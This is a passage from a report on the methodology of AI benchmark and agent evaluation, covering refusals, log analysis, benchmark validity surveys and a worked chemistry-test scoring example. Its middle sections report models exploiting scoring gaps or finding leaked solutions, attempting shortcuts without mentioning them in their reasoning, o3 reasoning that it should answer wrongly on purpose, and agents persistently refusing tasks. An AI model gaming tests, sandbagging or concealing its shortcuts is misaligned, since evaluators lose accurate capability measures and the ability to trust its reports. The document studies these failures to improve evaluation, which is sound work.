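Kirgis and colleagues report that tool errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of these errors are the evaluator's fault. Transluce, an AI research organisation, raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. But if the agent writes a command with the wrong syntax, the error should normally count against it, because using tools is part of the ability being tested. Missing software is a harder case when the agent could have installed it. It may be fair to expect an agent to notice and fix the problem in a test of software engineering, but doing so has little to do with a test of cryptography.

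A failed run may contain an error that didn't cause the failure. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs fail, and that tool errors occur in 30 of the failures and 25 of the successes. Errors occur in 60% of failures, but the success rate is only somewhat lower for runs with an error (25 of 55, or 45%) than for runs without one (25 of 45, or 56%). Even this gap may overstate the harm, because harder tasks take more commands and so give the agent more chances to make an error. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing success rates in this way and making causal claims only after an experiment, such as installing a missing tool and running the task again.

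### Refusals

AISI examined 6,390 logs from nine models that two unnamed developers released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model was run ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of the logs from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and in those logs 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent this refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 runs. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks that the model hadn't attempted.

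AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Under this rule, refusals lower a score more when they are concentrated on certain tasks than when they are spread across attempts at random. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of solving a task in ten attempts. If it refuses three of those attempts at random, it still has a 79% chance. But if it refuses every attempt at three tasks in ten, it can't solve any of those three. B4's refusals seem to have been concentrated on certain tasks. In sample logs from ten tasks that no model solved, it hardly used its main tools on seven.

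Other models refused less openly. They stopped working and told the user that the task was impossible, or gave instructions for doing it. In three models' logs for ten unsolved tasks, between 20% and 60% of the messages were these "soft refusals". They are hard to classify, because an agent that has run out of ideas may write the same thing. AISI acknowledges that it can't tell from its data which of the problems would disappear with a different prompt or different agent software.

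Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use four grades instead of a yes or no:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it persistently refuses and never attempts the task

An evaluator estimating reachable capability can grade a run with a partial refusal normally, because the agent still attempted the task. A critical refusal gives no information about ability, so the evaluator should try to remove it and rerun the task. Indirect refusals also need a rerun, because the evaluator can't tell from the log whether the agent was unwilling or unable. A user-facing score still counts any refusal that leaves the task unfinished as a failure.

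### Successes by an unintended route

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old logs for agents that had passed in ways the evaluators didn't intend. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) distinguishes between finding information that gives the solution away and exploiting a gap in the automatic scoring. It reports at least one of these in 0.3% of logs on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a specified software vulnerability. These figures are lower bounds and include only runs that passed.

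CAISI's *Background* holds that a success is invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model misunderstood the task. This is the right test for a capability score, because a shortcut taken by mistake inflates the score as much as a deliberate one. The model's willingness to break rules is a separate question that is important to anyone deploying it.

But the task's intent has to be clear, and it depends on the evaluation's purpose. On CVE-Bench, some agents crashed the target server by a generic method and never used the specified vulnerability. That is a failure if the test is of exploiting vulnerabilities, though a company worried about its website going down might count it as a success. CAISI now tells agents that such a run will fail. It also relaxed an old rule against looking up more about a vulnerability, and now lets agents download and inspect the software's source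 code, since human researchers often do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that rules forbidding legitimate methods make an agent look less capable than it would be in practice.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so a success counts only if the agent would still succeed under slightly different conditions. This is their reply to people who say that an agent clever enough to find a shortcut has shown its capability. A shortcut that would also work in the real job may meet the requirement.

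CAISI suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and marking them as failures if they are common. The choice mattered enormously for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in METR's test:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

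Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Even rare shortcuts can distort a comparison if only some models benefit from them. On Cybench, NIST found three runs in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet, one run in which o3 had, and none for the other models.

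Attempted shortcuts are much more common than successful ones. AISI's 2026 study found that every model it tested sometimes attempted them, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator shouldn't subtract that rate from GPT-5.4's score, because attempts that don't lead to a pass don't raise the score.

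### Errors and discretion in reading logs

Anyone who reads a log is another grader, with their own error rate. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that checking this grader would require another, and so on without end. Their τ-bench study gives some idea of how large the problem is. The table compares three other reviews with the study's hand-checked list of 25 faulty tasks, using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

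| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flagged tasks on the list of 25 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.44 |

The models missed very few of the tasks on the list but flagged nine and 12 tasks that weren't on it. These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the people who made the list started from the models' findings. The human teams also disagreed with each other on nine of the 50 tasks, so the list itself may contain errors.

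Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and cheaper than running more tasks. This is a good reason to use models to decide which logs people should read, but a weaker reason to let them change scores on their own, especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 logs contain a successful shortcut, and a model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 27 real cases and about 100 false ones. Most of the runs failed would be legitimate if all of the roughly 127 flagged runs were failed automatically. A person could instead check the flagged logs, which is far easier than reading all 10,000.

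The person would still miss the three cases that the model didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend checking a sample of unflagged logs as well. They also warn that model readers sometimes start doing the task themselves or report things that aren't in the log, and they suggest making the models cite the relevant passage. CAISI's reader models became much more reliable when given each task's intended solution. Simple keyword searches are no substitute. When Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed clear refusals that were worded differently.

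A log in which the model states no intention to underperform is weak evidence that it did its best. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the model o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer wrongly on purpose to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Evaluators could recognise this because the model wrote it down. But AISI found that models often attempted shortcuts without mentioning them in their reasoning and, when asked, described them as wrong less than half the time.

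Readers also have discretion over what counts as a fault, and AISI admits that its study lacked a tight protocol for this. How much that matters depends on the claim. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can delete a database, but correcting a score requires the readers' false positive and false negative rates, as with any grader.

As with audits of answer keys, the choice of which logs to read can bias the corrected score. Someone who reads only failed runs will mostly find reasons to raise the score, as in the CORE-Bench and τ-bench studies, and someone who looks only for cheating will mostly find reasons to lower it. Sampling both passes and failures reduces this bias, and hiding the models' names from the readers would make it harder for them to favor one model.

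## Surveys of benchmark practice and how to justify a scoring rule

Grading always involves some discretion, but evaluators can explain why a scoring rule suits the ability they want to measure. Many benchmark papers don't do this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers addressed whether the benchmark measures what its makers intended.

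### What 445 benchmark papers report

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a questionnaire about the ability it targets, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers base on the results.

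| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence or arguments that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses a judge model for at least some answers | 17.1% |
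| Requires a structured format, such as JSON, for at least some answers | 21.1% |

A definition doesn't always settle what the test should measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, and "harmlessness" is a typical case. In 435 of 453 assessments, though, they found that the paper's claims matched the scope of its own definition. A paper can meet that standard even if its task doesn't fully measure what it defines. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems.

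### Separating a skill from its format

Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the required answer format, allowing retries, and checking any program or model that extracts answers. In a chemistry test, an evaluator could ask trivial questions, such as the symbol for oxygen, in the same format as the hard ones. A model that gets the format wrong on the trivial questions has a formatting problem unrelated to graduate chemistry.

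Correcting the main score for this problem is harder. Suppose a model uses the right format on 90% of the trivial questions and scores 63% on the real test. Dividing 63% by 0.9 gives a corrected score of 70%, but this is valid only if format errors are equally common on the real test. They may be more common there, because the model writes more working before it answers hard questions. Reading the wrongly formatted answers avoids that assumption.

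If an evaluator retries by asking the whole question again, the model gets a second chance at the chemistry as well as the format. Asking it only to restate its earlier answer in the right format removes most of this advantage.

Changing the form of the answer can sometimes remove an unwanted demand. GSM8K's makers wanted to test reasoning about word problems, so they gave their model a calculator to keep arithmetic slips from counting against it. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates. For the cyclist question, "18 × 40 / 60" would then be correct, and the model would still have to turn the story into a calculation.

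### Why papers are imperfect evidence of practice

The review could underestimate good practice, because a paper may leave out a check that the benchmark's makers carried out. It could also overestimate good practice, because a paragraph of argument would be enough to count as directly addressing validity in the questionnaire. The share of benchmarks whose makers tested validity in an experiment is probably well below 53.4%.

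Papers also omit important scoring details. A review of papers would miss a fallback like MMAD's, which Hasan and Lwowski found in the released code.

The reviewers were not fully consistent. Pairs of reviewers assessed 46 of the papers, and their average kappa was 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, this version of kappa corresponds to 76% agreement, about what we would expect if each reviewer made random mistakes on 14% of papers. Mistakes at that rate would hardly affect a share near one half, such as the 53.4%, but they could turn a true share of 3% into a reported 16%. Reviewers probably made fewer mistakes about something as concrete as a statistical test, so the reported 16% is likely to be closer to the true share than in that example.

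The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals. It describes the people who make benchmarks but not the many others who run them with their own prompts and graders.

### Releasing the result on each question

Outsiders could check more of this if evaluators published the result on every question instead of only the average. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs such data, and point out that test makers in education routinely analyze each question before relying on the total score.

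One standard statistic is a question's discrimination, the correlation across models between the score on that question and the score on all the others. On a good question, models that do well on the rest tend to get it right. If the answer key is wrong, strong models may answer correctly and be marked wrong, so the correlation can fall to zero or below.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the discrimination of each question for 66 models on 567 MMLU questions and for 72 newer models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84. On two others, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. MMLU-Pro had far fewer questions with low or negative values, which is consistent with its makers' aim of a less noisy test, but some remained even after expert review.

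A low value is a reason to read the question, but doesn't by itself justify deleting it. With 66 models, a question with no real relation to the rest could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.24 and 0.24. The range is wider if many of the models are closely related.

Results on individual questions can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. One task in BabiQA, meant to test deduction, gives statements such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. When Jiang and colleagues grouped its 1,000 questions by which models succeeded on them, they got three groups that corresponded to the animal in the correct answer. This pattern, which the average score would not have revealed, suggests that some models favoured certain animals, perhaps because being afraid of a wolf is more plausible than being afraid of a mouse.

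But these statistics can miss a fault that affects every question. If an extractor misreads one model's answers throughout the test, that model scores badly on every question and the correlations between questions stay high. Evaluators need the model's outputs, as well as the right and wrong verdicts, to find that fault. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 422 of 454 assessments recorded a scoring method that needs only the outputs. If evaluators released those outputs, anyone could therefore apply a different scoring rule to most benchmarks.

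The main objection to publishing test questions is that they end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an unfair advantage to those with access, and that open data helps researchers detect contamination. This reply is only partly convincing, because detecting contamination doesn't make the test usable again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science instead recommends keeping questions or answers private.

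As a compromise, the evaluator could publish a table of verdicts that numbers the questions but omits their text. Anyone could then calculate discrimination, but not find out why a question produces strange results. The evaluator could also show the text and outputs to a few outside reviewers, and publish them once the test is retired. Benchmarks that are already public have little left to protect. Jiang and colleagues have collected more than 8 million responses and scores from 64 such datasets in the OpenEval repository.

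### Official guidance

Official guidance supports many of the same checks but leaves most scoring decisions to the evaluator. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a first draft of its guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results.

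It was probably still a draft in early December 2026. The updates page of NIST's evaluation centre lists no final version, though this is weak evidence because the page doesn't list the draft either. The international network's document also links to the first draft. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's document in July.

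The two guides are not independent, so their agreement on a point adds little evidence for either. NIST took part in the December 2025 meeting where the network reached its preliminary consensus, and the network took its three design principles (comparability, external validity and cost control) from NIST's draft.

The network's document is more specific about elicitation. It warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score by machine, and tells them to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, and has no general rule on whether a refusal or an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

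The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding in principle. According to the network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A scoring rule could fail any one of these and pass the others. For example, MMAD's released fallback is reproducible, but it gives credit for answers the model never gave.

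### Constant grading, flexible prompts

The network's one clear rule for comparing models is that evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, but whether they should use the same prompt depends on the purpose.

A grader affects only how the evaluator interprets a model's output, whereas a prompt affects the output itself. If a prompt suits a model badly, the model's answers are poor evidence of what it can do, and a better prompt may produce better evidence. But if one model has to match the answer key word for word while another gets credit for any equivalent answer, their scores measure different things and the gap between them means little.

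A fair comparison should hold every model to the same standard for a correct answer. Using the same grader doesn't guarantee this, as Lyu's box-only extractor showed. If one model's answers need a new extraction pattern, the evaluator can add it for all the models and rescore everything. Publishing the grading rules makes this easier for others to check. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes the firm's extraction pattern and the prompts for its answer-checking model.

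Letting evaluators choose prompts freely can inflate scores. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on 50 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. With the run variance of 0.05 from the earlier invented example, luck alone would make the chosen prompt look about five points better than it is. A model given ten tries would also have an unfair advantage over a model given one.

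The network therefore wants evaluators to choose prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, with a handful more for first experiments. A 200-question test would then have 40 to 60 questions left for the final test. At 74% accuracy, the standard error of the score would be about six percentage points, compared with three for all 200 questions. The network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tuning questions matters more. With a small test, it would be better to write 40 extra questions for tuning and keep all 200 for the final score.

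### A justification for a chemistry test

Suppose an evaluator uses a 200-question test to support the claim that a model can answer graduate chemistry questions written in plain English. Each answer is short, such as the name of a compound. To justify the scoring under the argument-based account of validity, the evaluator has to state what must be true for the score to support this claim.

The wording of the claim settles part of the evaluation's design. Reading English is part of the construct, so the evaluator shouldn't replace the questions with bare formulas. Following an answer template is not part of the construct. The questions have no answer options, so a model can't answer by elimination. The target is the average accuracy of a single attempt, without tools and with enough tokens to finish.

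The evaluator writes the following table after trying the test on 40 practice questions and before running the 200 real ones.

| Feature | Decision | Reason | Check | Result that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format slips | Accept any clear final answer | The claim is about chemistry, and a reader can find the answer anywhere in the text | Two chemists read the badly formatted answers without seeing the key | The chemists can't agree on what the model answered, so those answers count as wrong |
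| Refusals | Report the score with refusals wrong, then with all of them right | A refusal contains no chemistry | Ask harmless questions that need the same knowledge | The model gets most of the harmless questions wrong, so refusals simply count as wrong |
| Cut-off answers | Rerun them with four times the token limit | The claim sets no limit on length | Read the ends of the longer answers | The model repeats itself until it reaches the new limit, so the answer counts as wrong |
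| Prompt wording | Average over three plain wordings | The claim isn't about one template | Chemists confirm that all three ask for the same thing | One wording asks for something extra, such as a derivation, and becomes a separate test |
| Grader error | Use one judge model, with the answer key, for every model | Correct answers can take several forms | Chemists mark a sample of each model's answers | The judge's error rates differ clearly between models, so chemists mark every answer |
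| Run-to-run variation | Treat it as noise and average over it | The target is average accuracy | Run 50 questions five times each | Many questions succeed only once or twice in five runs, so "can answer" is too strong and the evaluator reports pass^5 as well |

The last column is the most important. A decision that no result could reverse is an assumption, and the evaluator should label it as one. The table also lets readers see later changes by comparing the final scoring with the original plan.

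Suppose the prompt asks for a last line starting with "Answer:". Under the first wording, the score changes as follows:

| Scoring step | Right answers out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only text after "Answer:" that matches the key exactly | 124 | 62% |
| Accept 14 more answers that the judge finds elsewhere in the text | 138 | 69% |
| Accept six more that use another name for the same compound, such as "ethanoic acid" for "acetic acid" | 144 | 72% |
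| Reject three of those 20 because a chemist sees that they name two different compounds | 141 | 70.5% |
| Rerun ten cut-off answers, of which seven are right | 148 | 74% |

The model also refused six questions. Counting all six as correct would give a score of 77%. The evaluator tries harmless questions on the same chemistry, and the model gets most of them right, so the evaluator reports both 74% and 77%. If the model had refused 40 questions, the range would be too wide to be useful, and the evaluator would need to get access to a version without safeguards or narrow the claim.

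A sceptic could object that nearly all the evaluator's decisions raise the score, which goes from 62% to 74%. Writing the table in advance only partly answers this, because practice questions can reveal which decisions will raise the score. A better answer is to look just as hard for undeserved credit. The chemists should read some answers that both the judge and the exact match marked right, to see whether the key is wrong or the model hedged. The evaluator should also find out whether the model has seen the questions before, since models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K. If the model scores far higher on the 200 questions than on newly written ones of equal difficulty, the 74% partly reflects memory.

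If the other two wordings give 73% and 75%, the average is 74%. The claim also covers other graduate questions, so the interval has to account for variation between questions, as NIST's AI 800-3 explains. If the variance components are 0.14 for questions, 0.0004 for wordings and 0.05 for runs, the standard error is 3.0 points and the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 80%.

The evaluator can now say that the model correctly answers about three quarters of graduate chemistry questions of this kind when somebody asks them in plain English. The test doesn't show that the model can plan an experiment or that it gives the same answer every time.

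### Which checks to do first

The network says it is an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first. The chemistry example suggests an order, because the checks differ greatly in the resources they require and in how much they can change the score.

The first step is to count the refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers. This takes minutes if the harness stores its logs, and it shows whether anything else is urgent. Ideally, the evaluator does this on a small trial run before paying for the full test.

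Reading answers should come next. If a chemist needs two minutes per answer, marking all 200 takes nearly seven hours. Starting with the 20 answers on which the exact match and the judge disagree takes only 40 minutes and, in this example, settles a difference of 8.5 points. Checking another 40, chosen at random from those on which they agree, takes 80 minutes. If the chemist finds no mistakes among these 40, the two graders could still both be wrong on up to about 7% of the answers on which they agree. That is good enough to support the claim about three quarters, but not to separate two models three points apart.

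An evaluator who tests only one model may not need a judge. A chemist working for a day would produce better labels, and a judge saves work only when there are several models or wordings to test.

More wordings and runs come later, since they reduce the random error by less than a point. With the same variance components, the options compare like this:

| Design | Answers to generate | Standard error |
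|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 200 | 3.7 points |
| Each question gets one of three wordings at random | 200 | 3.3 |
| One wording, three runs | 600 | 3.4 |
| Three wordings, one run each | 600 | 3.0 |
| Three wordings, ten runs each | 6,000 | 2.9 |

The second design is the best value because it costs no more than the first and is slightly more precise than running one wording three times. Running every wording ten times would waste money here, because most of the remaining error comes from having only 200 questions.

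The order depends on the purpose. Wang found that repeated runs become more valuable when two models answer the same questions. For agents, a single run can cost more than an hour of a person's time, so reading existing logs can be cheaper than generating new ones.

A small evaluator should keep the model's outputs, whatever else it leaves out. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist with a reason for each skipped item. If the outputs are saved, others can run the skipped scoring checks later, but an answer can't be recovered if the harness saved only that it was wrong.
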